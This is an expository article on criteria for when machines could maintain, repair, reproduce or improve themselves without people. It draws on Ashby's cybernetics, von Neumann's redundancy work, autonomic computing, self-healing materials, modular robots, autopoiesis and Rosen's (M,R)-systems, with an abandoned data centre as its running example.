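# Criteria for self-maintaining, self-improving and self-reproducing technological systems

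## The question and its basic terms

A self-maintaining technology would keep itself in working order, a self-reproducing one would build working copies of itself, and a self-improving one would raise its own performance. Animals and plants maintain and reproduce themselves, but almost all machines depend on people to power, repair, replace and redesign them. Human upkeep is any labour, decision, part or knowledge that people must keep supplying for a system to go on working. Since the 1940s, mathematicians, biologists and engineers have tried to say exactly what a machine would have to do to work without human upkeep.

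### A data centre without its staff

A data centre is a building full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Suppose its staff and contractors leave for good, while the electricity company and the rest of the world carry on as before.

Very little changes for a while after the staff leave. Valves and fans keep adjusting the cooling, and software keeps spreading the work across the machines. The staff's absence even removes human error, which ITPro's *Data center staff are getting burnt out* lists among the biggest causes of outages.

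Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs, the processors on which AI models train, that had 17 failures in 55 days, about one every three days. Bigger clusters fail more often. Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. Software handles some failures without human help. Some faults need only a restart of the program. For others, the management system takes the whole machine out of service and moves the job to one of three spares. Automatic retrying succeeded in 4 of 12 series of attempts, compared with a 12.5 per cent success rate for manual recovery, though 12 series is a small sample.

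Spares run out, however. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovery from hardware faults, cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many of the faults needing repair by the vendor. Lablup's three spares among 63 machines are a margin of just under 5 per cent. At IBM's rates that margin would last between one and two and a half months if every fault were permanent, though many are not. A larger reserve would last longer but would also run out. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, estimated that large systems would need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity to keep running through GPU failures, but that capacity covers the wait for a repair, and in the case considered here nobody comes to make one. The wait depends on people even where recovery is highly automated. *SIGMA* (2025), which reports on a training platform of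 up to 2,144 processors, names outside servicing schedules as the main limit on how quickly broken machines returned.

A mains failure would stop the site much sooner. According to ABB, a maker of electrical equipment, backup batteries last two to ten minutes and a diesel generator's tank lasts 24 to 72 hours. The industry standard reported by Mission Critical, a trade magazine, requires at least 12 hours of fuel. Cooling may fail even before the batteries run out. Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* modelled a total loss of mains power and found that temperatures could climb quickly in a system with no store of cold water. Even if the site avoids all of these failures, it will eventually stop as its hardware ages. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years, after which somebody has to make another.

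### Six kinds of work

The departed staff, their contractors and their suppliers did several different jobs, which people ordinarily group under phrases such as "keeping it going".

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Keeping chosen variables within working limits despite disturbances | A refrigerator returns to its set temperature after somebody opens the door |
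| Self-repair | Restoring a function after a part has failed, without outside help | A self-sealing tyre closes around a nail hole |
| Self-maintenance | Offsetting wear and failure indefinitely, which includes replacing parts and the things that do the repairs | An oak grows new leaves, bark and roots for centuries |
| Self-production | Making the very components whose operation makes the components | A yeast cell builds the enzymes that build its enzymes |
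| Self-reproduction | Making a working copy through the system's own machinery, such that the copy can do the same | A strawberry plant puts out runners, which root and put out runners of their own |
| Self-improvement | A change that a system makes to itself and that raises its performance on a stated measure | A typist practises and types more words a minute |

The abandoned data centre regulates itself well and repairs itself a little. It does not maintain itself, because the software that steers work away from failed machines runs on machines that will also fail. It does not make its own chips or build a second data centre. It might still improve, since a program running there could keep learning to play better chess until the cooling failed.

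Some of the six overlap by definition, since a system must repair itself to maintain itself, but none of them implies all the others. A mule heals its cuts, renews its blood and keeps its temperature steady for decades, but mules almost never have offspring. A computer virus multiplies across thousands of machines but repairs neither its own damaged copies nor the computers it depends on. (Whether the virus reproduces itself is disputable, because the infected computer does the actual copying.) The self-sealing tyre seals nail punctures but does not renew its tread as it wears away, and the chess program does nothing to maintain or improve its own hardware.

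Reproduction can also stand in for maintenance. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, a history of the idea, point out that the reliability of a single machine matters less if it can make further copies before it breaks. The best-known design for a self-reproducing machine, which the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s, had no means of self-maintenance, and they note in the chapter *From Idea to Reality* that damage from its surroundings could easily have disabled it. Similarly, a field of poppies can still be there after a decade even though each plant dies within a year.

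### What a criterion has to fix

A field of poppies maintains itself, although no single plant in it does. A criterion gives a definite answer only if it states where the system ends, what may come in from outside, and how long the test runs.

The choice of system boundary causes the most confusion in practice. Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, defines an "unmanned" data centre as one with no personnel on site, and such places exist. But that definition sets the boundary at the site's perimeter, so it leaves out the visiting workers who do much of the maintenance. In *Data center staff on-site*, written for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, Ascierto (2021) reported that most on-site technicians already left major preventive maintenance to visiting vendors, whom they escorted around the building. She expected that most visitors to small unstaffed sites would be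 vendors swapping components. She added that people had discussed self-healing data centres for at least a decade, but nobody had achieved one. A site can therefore have no staff of its own and still need as much human work as before.

The opposite mistake is to draw the system's boundary too widely. The data centre, its contractors, the power stations, the chip factories and everybody who works in them together maintain themselves. That is true of the human economy as a whole, but it is not evidence that the machines can maintain themselves without people. A test of whether a technology needs people must leave them outside the boundary.

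A definition of self-reproduction must also specify what the system may take from its surroundings. Taylor and Dorin hold that no system is strictly *self*-reproducing, since copies always come from a suitable structure in a suitable environment. They therefore define a self-reproducing machine as one that can collect and process its raw materials and manufacture a copy of itself "within a defined range of environments". *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of their book, describes a trade-off in which a machine can be simpler if it leaves more of the job to its surroundings, but might reproduce in a wider range of places if it controls more of the process itself. A robot that assembles a copy of itself from ready-made motors and circuit boards meets a far easier criterion than one that has to begin with ore. Von Neumann said more generally in 1949 that calling an automaton good or bad,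 or reliable or unreliable, means nothing until one has specified the milieu in which it operates.

The length of the test alone can determine the result. The empty data centre passes a one-day test if its fuel tank is full, even if the mains fail. It might pass a one-month test with mains power and a few spares, but it fails a ten-year test however much fuel and however many spares it has. If the test is too short, a system can pass because it is durable, without maintaining anything. A sundial, for example, can work for three centuries without maintenance. A sensible test period is therefore longer than the life of the system's parts, and in particular of whatever does the repairing, because a repair robot that nobody can repair only delays the failure.

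### Open to the world, closed to human help

Even a system that "needs nothing from us" cannot run for ever on its own resources. Any system that maintains its structure against wear must take in usable energy and give off waste heat, and one that grows or multiplies must also take in matter. The oak takes in light, water and carbon dioxide, and gives off oxygen, heat and dead leaves. It still needs no human upkeep, because the light and rain arrive without anyone's help. *The Next Evolution* lists similar requirements for any physical machine that reproduces itself, which would have to gather and store materials and energy, withstand disturbances, and clear away or recycle its dead parts before they built up and got in the way.

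An input counts as human upkeep if people have to work to keep it coming. Grid electricity counts today because people run the power stations. Sunlight on a solar panel does not, but replacing the panel in thirty years will, unless the system can do that too. An inventory of energy and matter would not distinguish maize from a wild grass, because both take in the same light, water and minerals. But maize kernels stay attached to the cob, and the crop would soon die out if people did not strip and sow them.

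Knowledge is also an input, though it is easy to overlook because it is not a physical supply. In Cotra and Lee's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers knew about particular machines and their settings was never written down. His opponent, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, raises the converse possibility, in which AI systems hold all the expertise and direct unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Both systems would fail a test of independence from people, Lee's because it depends on human knowledge and Cotra's because it still needs human labour, though not human knowledge.

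### Being able to do without people, and actually doing without them

A household that could grow all its own vegetables but buys them from a shop still relies on the shop. If the shop closes, being able to grow vegetables helps only if the household can harvest a crop before its stored food runs out.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra 2026) defines a milestone for machines as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if all people died. Cotra notes that a sufficiently capable AI might still miss this milestone. If people had kept building and running the power plants themselves and then vanished, the AI might struggle to build and deploy the robots it needed to maintain the grid. She sees it as an advantage that her definition depends on how the world is arranged as well as on what the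 AI can do, because she expects companies to hand the work over almost as soon as AI can do it. Anyone who expects slower adoption has reason to date the ability and the independence separately, since they could be years apart.

Checking whether people are present settles neither question. A site that is unstaffed between service visits still depends on people, and people may work in a system that no longer needs them. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, people still do odd tasks, and nobody is sure how irreplaceable those people are. An operator could test a single building by keeping everyone out for a year. Nobody can run that experiment on a whole economy, so the judgement has to rest on an inventory of what people still do and an argument about how fast something else could take it over.

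### Who asked what

The question of whether machines could continue without people is older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler raised it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. He treated feeding, repairing and reproducing machines as separate services that people perform, and considered what would happen to the machines "were mankind to cease". In 1879 the novelist George Eliot imagined machines that had acquired "self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction", a passage quoted in Taylor and Dorin's chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*. Von Neumann treated part of the question mathematically in lectures in 1948 and 1949. He asked how one automaton could build another at least as complicated as itself, when manufacturing machines usually make things simpler than themselves.

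In the same years the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), was asking how a machine could stay within its working limits in surroundings its designer had not foreseen. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela asked what kind of organisation makes something alive, whatever its material, and coined the word autopoiesis for their answer. In the summer of 1980 a NASA study group took up the more practical question of whether a factory on the Moon could build further factories out of lunar soil without workers on site. In the 2020s AI companies began to test whether their models could copy themselves and keep running unaided. In January 2026, more than 160 years after Butler's letter, Cotra asked a question close to his, about when AI systems would be able to carry on if every human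 being "suddenly dropped dead".

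## Regulation and repair

### Essential variables

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) defined survival exactly, using the example of a mouse attacked by a cat. An observer lists all the states the mouse could be in and marks those that count as a living mouse. The mouse survives if it ends up in one of the marked states, so a mouse that escapes with one ear missing has survived, but a mouse in four pieces has not. A few measurable quantities, which Ashby called essential variables, are usually enough to separate the marked states from the rest. An animal lives as long as each of its essential variables, such as blood volume, stays within physiological limits.

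An engineer can treat a machine in the same way. The essential variables of a server might be the temperature of its chips and the voltage of its power supply. Somebody has to choose them. Ashby admitted that observers mark off the "living" states for practicality and convenience, and for a machine the choice usually reflects what its owner wants from it.

A regulator is whatever limits the effect of disturbances on the essential variables. A tortoise's shell regulates passively, by reducing bites and blows to slight pressure on the tissue underneath. A fencer without armour regulates actively, by watching the opponent and parrying. Ashby judged both by how little of the disturbance gets through. He imagined a buyer who tests two water baths for a day and compares their temperature records. The better bath has the flatter record, from which nobody could tell what outside heat or cold had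 reached the bath.

### The homeostat

A thermostat copes only with the kinds of disturbance its designer expected. If an electrician wires it backwards, so that it turns the heating on when the room is warm, it will drive the temperature further and further from the set point. Ashby wanted a machine that could recover even from a fault like that, and in the late 1940s he built one, the homeostat.

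The homeostat had four identical units, each built to keep the angle of a pivoted magnet within limits. Each magnet's angle controlled an electric current that flowed to all four units, including its own, and these currents turned the magnets. A push on one magnet therefore disturbed all four. How the magnets then moved depended on the settings of the connections, which fixed how strongly and in which direction each current acted.

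1. If the settings made the feedback negative, the currents pushed the magnets back towards the centre, and the machine came to rest with its settings unchanged.
2. If the settings made the feedback positive, the magnets moved further and further out until at least one of them crossed its limit.
3. A magnet beyond its limit closed a relay, which moved a switch in that unit to the next of 25 positions. Ashby had taken the values for these positions from a table of random numbers, so the new settings had nothing to do with the particular fault.
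4. If the new settings also failed, the switch moved on again. If they worked, the magnet came back within its limit, the relay opened, and the switch stayed where it was.

The homeostat had an inner loop that corrected small disturbances and an outer loop that rewired the inner one when it failed. Ashby called such a machine ultrastable. Its four switches had 25 positions each, giving 390,625 combinations. When Ashby reversed a connection, or fastened two magnets together so that they had to move as one, the switches stepped until the machine was stable again. Strix Research's *Ashby Design for a Brain*, a paraphrase of the chapter in which he described the machine, treats this as adaptation to constraints that were not in the designer's specification.

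However, the machine searches at random, so if only one combination in 100,000 works, it needs about 100,000 trials on average. An essential variable is out of bounds during the search. This is harmless when the only effect is that magnets swing about, but a power station that tried control settings at random might burn down before it found one that worked. The homeostat also kept no record of what had worked before, so it might have to search again when an old disturbance returned.

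The homeostat's main limitation was that its switches could only rearrange connections between working parts. They could compensate for a reversed lead, but they could not replace a burnt-out relay. Ashby had to do that himself, and he also supplied the electricity, the limits and the 25 sets of values.

### How much variety a regulator needs

A regulator with too few responses will let some disturbances through, however well it is designed. Ashby worked out how many responses a regulator needs by imagining a game played on a table, where each row stands for a disturbance and each column for a response. One player chooses a row, and the regulator sees that choice and picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome, and the regulator tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible.

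Suppose the weather would warm a room by a whole number of degrees from 1 to 9, and the room has a cooler with settings that lower the temperature by 0, 3 or 6 degrees. The table below gives the net change in temperature.

| Warming by the weather | Cooler at 0 | Cooler at 3 | Cooler at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | −2 | −5 |
| 2 | **2** | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | **3** | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 4 | **1** | −2 |
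| 5 | 5 | **2** | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | **3** | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | **1** |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | **2** |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | **3** |

The choices in bold leave three outcomes, a rise of 1, 2 or 3 degrees. No other way of using the three settings could leave fewer, because with nine disturbances, at least one setting must be used for three or more of them. No outcome occurs twice in the same column, so those disturbances lead to at least three different outcomes.

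In general, a regulator with *c* responses to *r* disturbances cannot hold the number of outcomes below *r*/*c*. Ashby measured variety as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, which turns the division into a subtraction: the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. This is the law of requisite variety, which he summed up as "only variety can destroy variety".

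The proof assumes that no outcome repeats within a column, meaning that if the cooler stayed on one setting, each kind of weather would produce a different temperature. Thick walls could make this false by evening out the weather. If each outcome then appeared three times in every column, three settings might be enough to hold the room at a single temperature. Ashby's extended version of the law subtracts a further term for such repetition, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls buffering.

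Ashby stressed that no new device or electronic circuit could disprove the law, because it concerns the possible arrangements of a table and does not depend on experiment. But the law limits only the number of outcomes, not how bad they are. A cooler with settings of 0, 1 and 2 degrees could also reduce the nine kinds of weather to three outcomes, but these would be rises of 1, 4 and 7 degrees. A regulator therefore needs the right responses as well as enough of them.

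A regulator must identify each disturbance and pass on its orders quickly enough to counter it. In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. These orders can carry about 6.3 bits a second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities. If that is normally enough to steer safely, the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten the ship normally vary by no more than about 6.3 bits a second.

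In repair, the disturbances are faults. Software that can restart a program or move it to a spare computer has two responses, and if neither fixes a fault, the fault remains until a technician provides another. Much human upkeep consists of responding to rare or awkward faults, because sending a person costs less than building a machine that can handle every fault.

### Ashby's argument against self-organization

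Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, argued that strictly speaking no machine can change its own organization from bad to good. The homeostat looks like such a machine, and Ashby had at first encouraged this description. Ashby (1947), in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, disputed the widespread view that a machine could not be fully determinate and also undergo spontaneous changes of internal organization.

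He accepted that separate parts can join up by themselves, and called this "perfectly straightforward" in a passage quoted in *More on self-organisation varieties* (Berrisford, 2017). But he objected to the idea that a machine can change itself from a bad way of behaving to a good one. The argument has six steps.

1. The organization of a machine is the rule that takes each of its states to the next.
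2. If a machine is to change its own organization, a different rule has to replace this one, and the cause of the replacement has to lie inside the machine.
3. Everything inside the machine that could affect what it does next is part of its state.
4. Suppose, then, that some state triggers the change, so that the machine follows rule *f* before it reaches that state and rule *g* afterwards. "Follow *f* before and *g* afterwards" is itself a single rule that covers every state, and this rule has not changed.
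5. A real change of rule therefore needs a cause outside the machine, which means that another machine must act on it.
6. The machine may look self-organizing to somebody who watches it alone, but in fact it is one part of a larger whole, and another part has reorganized it.

In the homeostat, the magnets and their currents seem to organize themselves, but the relays and switches do the reorganizing. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in his notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* that the 1947 paper already defined organization in the same way. The paper showed how the organization could *apparently* change if some variables were step functions, which stay constant for a time and then jump. The homeostat's switches behave like that, so an observer who ignored them would conclude that the magnets had begun to follow a new rule.

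Ashby anticipated the objection that the magnets and switches belong to one machine, and that nobody has to reach in and turn the switches. On his definition, his argument still holds for this enlarged machine. It also has a single fixed rule, which covers magnets and switches together, so it has only passed from one state to another, and the fourth step applies to it as well. The same would be true if one enlarged the system further.

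But if a mouse follows fixed physical laws, then by this argument it cannot be self-organizing in Ashby's sense either, and neither can a forest or the whole Earth. Since nothing could meet this criterion, it does not help to separate machines that need people from machines that do not. Shalizi also doubts that most people mean this by self-organization. They might mean, for instance, that the wiring or the program has changed. A computer can overwrite its own program without changing its organization in Ashby's sense, because its processor still executes instructions in the same way.

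Ashby did not think that a fixed overall rule prevented the parts from improving. In a passage quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, he claimed that every isolated, determinate system with unchanging laws will develop organisms adapted to their environments. His reason was that such systems move towards equilibrium, leaving most of their possible states and keeping to a few, which amounts to a kind of selection. Shalizi considers a similar passage in Ashby's *Design for a Brain* an overstatement, since some chaotic systems wander through almost all of their states and never settle. Still, the claim is hard to reconcile with any reading of the 1962 argument in which machines need outside help to adapt.

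The argument is still useful for deciding where the system boundary lies. Whenever a machine seems to correct itself, some mechanism makes the change, and something determines which results count as correct. The machine did the work itself if that mechanism is a set of switches inside its cabinet, but not if it is a technician with a laptop. By this test the homeostat rewired itself, although Ashby supplied the standard of success and the set of possible settings. The mechanism that makes the changes also has limits. The homeostat's switches had only twenty-five positions, and they could not replace themselves when they wore out.

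### Redundancy and voting

The simplest protection against a broken part is to have more copies of it than the job requires. In a 1956 paper, von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from unreliable components. One of his answers was to have three copies of each component perform the same operation, with a voting device that passes on whichever result at least two of them give.

Suppose each copy gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, and the copies err independently. The majority is wrong if two or all three copies err, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is 1 per cent, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, so voting cuts errors by a factor of more than thirty.

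The voting device can also fail. If it too errs 1 per cent of the time, the final answer is wrong slightly more than 1 per cent of the time, so the two extra copies do not make a single step more reliable. Von Neumann's method is still valuable in a long calculation, where errors would otherwise build up from step to step. He triplicated the voting devices as well and put a vote after every stage. The error rate then settles slightly above that of a single voting device, provided that each device errs less than one time in six. Above that threshold, errors accumulate until the answer is no better than a coin toss.

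Voting hides faults without repairing them, and over a long enough period it can make a system less reliable. Suppose that a component lasts 12 years on average and is equally likely to fail at any age. With three copies running, the first failure comes after 4 years on average, and the second comes 6 years after that, leaving no working majority. The triplicated system therefore lasts only 10 years on average, 2 years less than a single component. It is far less likely than a single component to fail within a month, but more likely to fail within 15 years.

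With fault detection, the system can remove each dead copy from the vote and run until the last one fails, which takes 4 + 6 + 12 = 22 years on average. Identifying the faulty copy is easy with three copies, since the odd one out is probably at fault. When only two remain and they disagree, the system needs another test to find the faulty one, such as a problem with a known answer. The detector can also raise false alarms and remove good parts. These calculations assume that the copies fail independently, but a shared power supply or a mistake in the common design can disable all three at once.

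A system that can detect broken parts can replace them from a store of spares, but the store will run out unless it is refilled. If 100 parts fail each year, a stock of 500 spares lasts five years.

### Who repairs the repairers?

Even with a full store of spares, a machine has to fit them, and that machine will also break down. Robots that can repair one another avoid the need for an endless series of repair machines, each maintaining the last, but only if each robot does more repairs than it needs.

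A hypothetical plant has 1,000 modules that need a total of 100 repairs a year. Each robot can make 25 repairs a year but needs 5 itself. With *n* robots, the plant keeps up if 25*n* is at least 100 + 5*n*, so it needs five robots. They make 125 repairs a year, 100 to the modules and 25 to one another. Four robots could repair all the modules but would have no time for the 20 repairs they need themselves.

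The number of robots the plant needs depends heavily on how often they break. If each needed 20 repairs a year, the plant would need 20 robots, and at 24 repairs a year it would need 100. At 25 or more, no number would be enough, because every extra robot would create at least as much repair work as it could do. Showing that one robot can repair another is therefore not enough to establish self-maintenance. A criterion should also compare how many repairs a repairer can do with how many it needs.

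Five robots are enough only on average, because they have no spare capacity. If 110 modules fail in one year, ten will still be waiting for repair at the end of it, and an ordinary year will not clear the backlog. A sixth robot would raise capacity to 150 repairs a year and demand to 130, leaving room for 20 more in a bad year.

The calculation also assumes that the robots can repair every fault. Suppose they can fix all but one in fifty of their own breakdowns. Five robots break down 25 times a year, so one is lost permanently about every two years. The plant will fall behind even though 98 per cent of the repairs to its robots succeed. Statistics on the share of repairs that a system automates can therefore mislead, because the long-run outcome may depend on the few that still need a person.

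Finally, repairs use up parts. If each repair to a module takes one spare, a store of 500 will be empty after five years. By then the robots will also have needed 125 repairs, and perhaps as many parts of their own. The plant must then make new parts from raw material or import them, and adding more robots of the same kind would not help.

### IBM's autonomic computing

In 2001 Paul Horn, the head of research at IBM, called for computer systems that could manage themselves, as the autonomic nervous system manages a person's heartbeat. He worried that computing was becoming too complex for the available administrators. Horn proposed eight criteria for what he called autonomic computing. The system must keep track of its own components, reconfigure itself as conditions change, keep looking for better ways to work, recover from faults and defend itself against attack. It must also monitor its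 surroundings, work with other systems through open standards, and anticipate what its users need while hiding the complexity from them.

Two years later Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess, also of IBM, concentrated on four of these abilities: self-configuration, self-optimization, self-healing and self-protection. They proposed a control loop in which software monitors a component, analyses the readings, plans a change and carries it out, using stored knowledge at every step. This resembles the homeostat's outer loop, except that the software diagnoses the problem instead of trying random settings.

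People are still needed at several points. Administrators set the goals. In Kephart and Chess's example of self-healing, software diagnoses a fault from log files, looks for a matching patch, installs it and tests the result. Programmers write the patches, and if no patch exists, the software alerts a programmer. Horn's criteria also do not require a system to replace its own hardware, so a system could meet all eight and still depend on technicians to change its disks and on a factory to make new ones.

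Horn's criteria are reasonable for his purpose, which was to save administrators' work. They are too loose as criteria for self-maintenance because they include no test period and no rule for which human contributions would count as failure. An ordinary laptop that restarts a crashed program and installs its own updates already meets several of them to some degree.

### Materials that heal

Some materials can close their own cracks without any computer. Scott White and colleagues at the University of Illinois described a well-known example in 2001. They mixed tiny capsules of a liquid healing agent and particles of a catalyst into an epoxy resin. A spreading crack tears the capsules open, and the liquid flows into the gap, where the catalyst hardens it. In fracture tests, the healed samples recovered as much as 75 per cent of their original toughness.

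A capsule can release its liquid only once, so there may be none left to heal a second crack in the same place. In 2007 Kathleen Toohey and colleagues, from the same university, put the liquid in a network of channels beneath a coating and healed repeated cracks up to seven times. Other polymers heal through chemical bonds that break and re-form, so they need no liquid, but many heal only when heated from outside.

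These materials restore a function after damage without anyone having to find the crack, so they meet the definition of self-repair for that kind of damage. By the law of requisite variety, this achievement is narrow, because the epoxy has only one response, which works on small cracks but not when a corner breaks off. People made the capsules and the catalyst, and the resin cannot make more of either.

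### Robots that take parts from other robots

A robot built from interchangeable modules could repair itself with parts from other machines. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues at Columbia University tested this idea in *Robot metabolism* (*Science Advances*, July 2025). They use "metabolism" to mean growth in which one machine consumes another.

According to *Robots Have Worked up an Appetite*, an article on the engineering site Control.com, their definition sets two conditions. The robot may not rely on active support from humans or any other system, and it may build new functions only out of parts from existing robots. The comparison with biology is based on all known life using different combinations of the same 20 amino acids. A small set of standard parts would similarly allow one robot to reuse parts that another no longer needed.

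The standard part in the experiments was the Truss Link, a motorized bar that can lengthen and shorten. Columbia Engineering compares it to the magnetic sticks of the construction toy Geomag. According to Wyder and colleagues, the connectors at its ends contain permanent magnets, work at any orientation, and have no actuator of their own. Bars can therefore join at many angles. A single bar can do little more than crawl, but several together can form a frame that changes shape and moves.

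In the experiments, separate links joined into flat shapes, some of which folded into three-dimensional robots. One robot, a tetrahedron made of six links, picked up a seventh and used it like a walking stick. Columbia Engineering reports that this increased its speed downhill by more than 66.5 per cent. The comparison between the robot with and without the extra link is clear, but it covers one task on a slope, with a suitable link already within reach.

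Exchanging parts is a form of self-repair that can keep some robots running much longer than they would otherwise last. Suppose ten tetrahedral robots are each built from six links, and half of the sixty links, chosen at random, eventually fail. If the robots cannot exchange parts, each has only about a 1 in 84 chance that all six of its links still work, so most likely none of the ten is intact. If they can exchange parts freely, the thirty working links are enough for five complete robots.

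Reusing links from other robots does not create any working links, so once fewer than six remain, the robots cannot form a tetrahedron. Wyder argues in Columbia Engineering's announcement that true autonomy requires robots to sustain themselves physically as well as think for themselves. His experiments covered one part of physical self-maintenance, the reuse of finished modules. People designed and built the motors, batteries, circuits and magnets inside each link, wrote the control software, and laid out the links and the terrain. The second condition in the definition allows this because it treats robot parts as food, much like the amino acids in an animal's diet. But an animal breaks down its food and builds its own proteins from the pieces, whereas a Truss Link robot can only attach or discard a whole link, including its motor and battery.

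## Self-production

A liver cell keeps certain quantities within limits, as Ashby's homeostat did, but it also makes the parts that do this. These parts are enzymes, proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions. Many break down within hours or days, and the cell replaces them using other enzymes it has made.

A thermostat restores a variable, the temperature of a room, but it does not produce any of its own parts. Something else has to make them.

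The British cyberneticist Stafford Beer connected regulation with self-production, or autopoiesis, in his preface to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), explaining that an autopoietic system is a homeostat whose critical variable is its own organization. Ashby had used "organization" for the rule that takes a machine from one state to the next, whereas Maturana and Varela meant the relations between parts that make something the kind of thing it is. Those relations can persist even if every measurable property of the parts changes. Whitaker (2000), in *Tutorial 2*, a guide to the theory, stresses that making new components is only the means by which the system keeps its organization constant.

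### The six-step test

According to the cognitive scientist Randall Beer, in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, scientists who try to say what life is usually list either its ingredients or its typical activities, such as metabolism and growth. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, looked instead at how a living thing's parts come to exist. Their paper includes a test in six steps, which Whitaker (2001), in *Autopoiesis Checklist*, sets out one by one. In plain words, the questions are:

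1. Can an observer tell where the thing stops and its surroundings begin?
2. Does it consist of parts?
3. Do the relations between the parts explain how they act on and change one another?
4. Do the parts at the boundary form that boundary through their own interactions? A line that exists only because an observer drew it does not count.
5. Do processes inside the thing produce the parts of the boundary, either from earlier parts or from material that comes in from outside?
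6. Do they produce all the other parts too? A part that the thing does not make is acceptable only if the production of other parts permanently needs it.

A single "no" ends the test. The table applies it to five cases.

| Case | First failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Living cell | None | Fatty molecules line up to form a membrane, and enzymes inside make those molecules and one another |
| Candle flame | Step 4 | The bright edge marks where burning happens, but gases stream through it and nothing there holds together |
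| Salt crystal | Step 5 | The ions on its faces hold one another in place, but they came ready-made from the solution |
| Car factory | Step 5 | Builders put up its walls, and the factory makes cars |
| Self-charging robot | Step 5 | Another factory made its casing, and charging makes no parts |

Even a cell passes the test only on a generous reading, because it does not make the water and metal ions that its enzymes need. The original wording of the sixth step is inconsistent, since the condition for passing allows some parts that the system does not make, while the condition for failing excludes all such parts. The strict reading would exclude every known cell, so the generous one must be the intended one.

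The flame could be said to make its own parts if only its radicals count as parts. Radicals are short-lived fragments of molecules that burning depends on, and some of the reactions that use them up produce more than they consume. But the flame has no boundary that holds the radicals together, and it does not make the wick that feeds it. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, makes a similar distinction. Flames and whirlpools show spontaneous order, but they do not produce or repair the things that maintain it.

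The crystal fails step 5. That step lets a system build its boundary by joining up material from outside, but only if the material enters through the boundary, and the ions attach to the crystal's surface without passing through it. The crystal would also fail step 6, because the ions inside it produce nothing.

The car factory is allopoietic, to use Maturana and Varela's term. The *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* defines allopoietic systems as those whose operation results in something other than the maintenance of their own organization. A brickworks that had baked the bricks for its own walls might pass step 5, but it would fail step 6 unless it also made its kilns.

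None of the six steps involves offspring, so a mule would not fail them for being sterile. Freitas and Merkle (2004) note in their engineering survey, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that an autopoietic machine may or may not be able to replicate.

### Rosen's loop of makers

If an enzyme makes a product, something has to make the enzyme, and something else has to make that. In 1958, the American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen proposed a way out of this regress that he called the (M,R)-system, for metabolism and repair. It consists of three mappings, which are rules that assign an output to each input.

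- Metabolism, *f*, turns a raw material *a* into a product *b*, so *f*(*a*) = *b*.
- Repair, Φ, uses the product to make the metabolism, so Φ(*b*) = *f*. Rosen's "repair" means making a new *f*, which is closer to replacement.
- Replication, β, uses the metabolism to make the repair mapping, so β(*f*) = Φ. It does not copy the whole organism.

The regress seems to start again with β, because something must produce β too. Rosen's solution was to let the product *b* serve as β. Suppose there are three possible repair mappings, and each would make a different metabolism (*f*₁, *f*₂ or *f*₃) from *b*. If the system contains *b* and *f*₂, its repair mapping must be the one that makes *f*₂ from *b*. The product therefore determines a rule that assigns each metabolism its repair mapping, and this rule is β. The construction fails if two of the repair mappings would make the same metabolism from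 *b*, because *b* and *f* would then no longer determine Φ uniquely.

The mathematics shows that such a rule exists, but it does not provide a chemical process that carries out the rule.

Rosen described the result in Aristotle's terms. The efficient cause of a loaf is the baker, and its material cause is the flour. In a cell, the enzymes are efficient causes and the molecules they work on are material causes. A system is closed to efficient causation if it makes all of its own efficient causes, though its materials may come from outside. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machinery, are a real example of how production can form a closed loop. They make their own proteins and the enzymes that copy out their RNA.

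In 1991 Rosen claimed that a physical system is an organism exactly when it has this closure. His criterion is close to autopoiesis but has no equivalent of step 4, because three mappings can form a loop without a membrane around them.

### Two constraints that maintain each other

The philosophers and biologists who followed Rosen wanted a version of his account that dealt with energy and time, and Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio supplied one in 2015. They defined a constraint as something that acts on a process and stays the same while the process runs. Kauffman and Roli (2024) give the example of a cannon. The barrel directs the explosion so that it pushes the ball, and the barrel is still there afterwards. But making the barrel took work, and firing the cannon does not make another.

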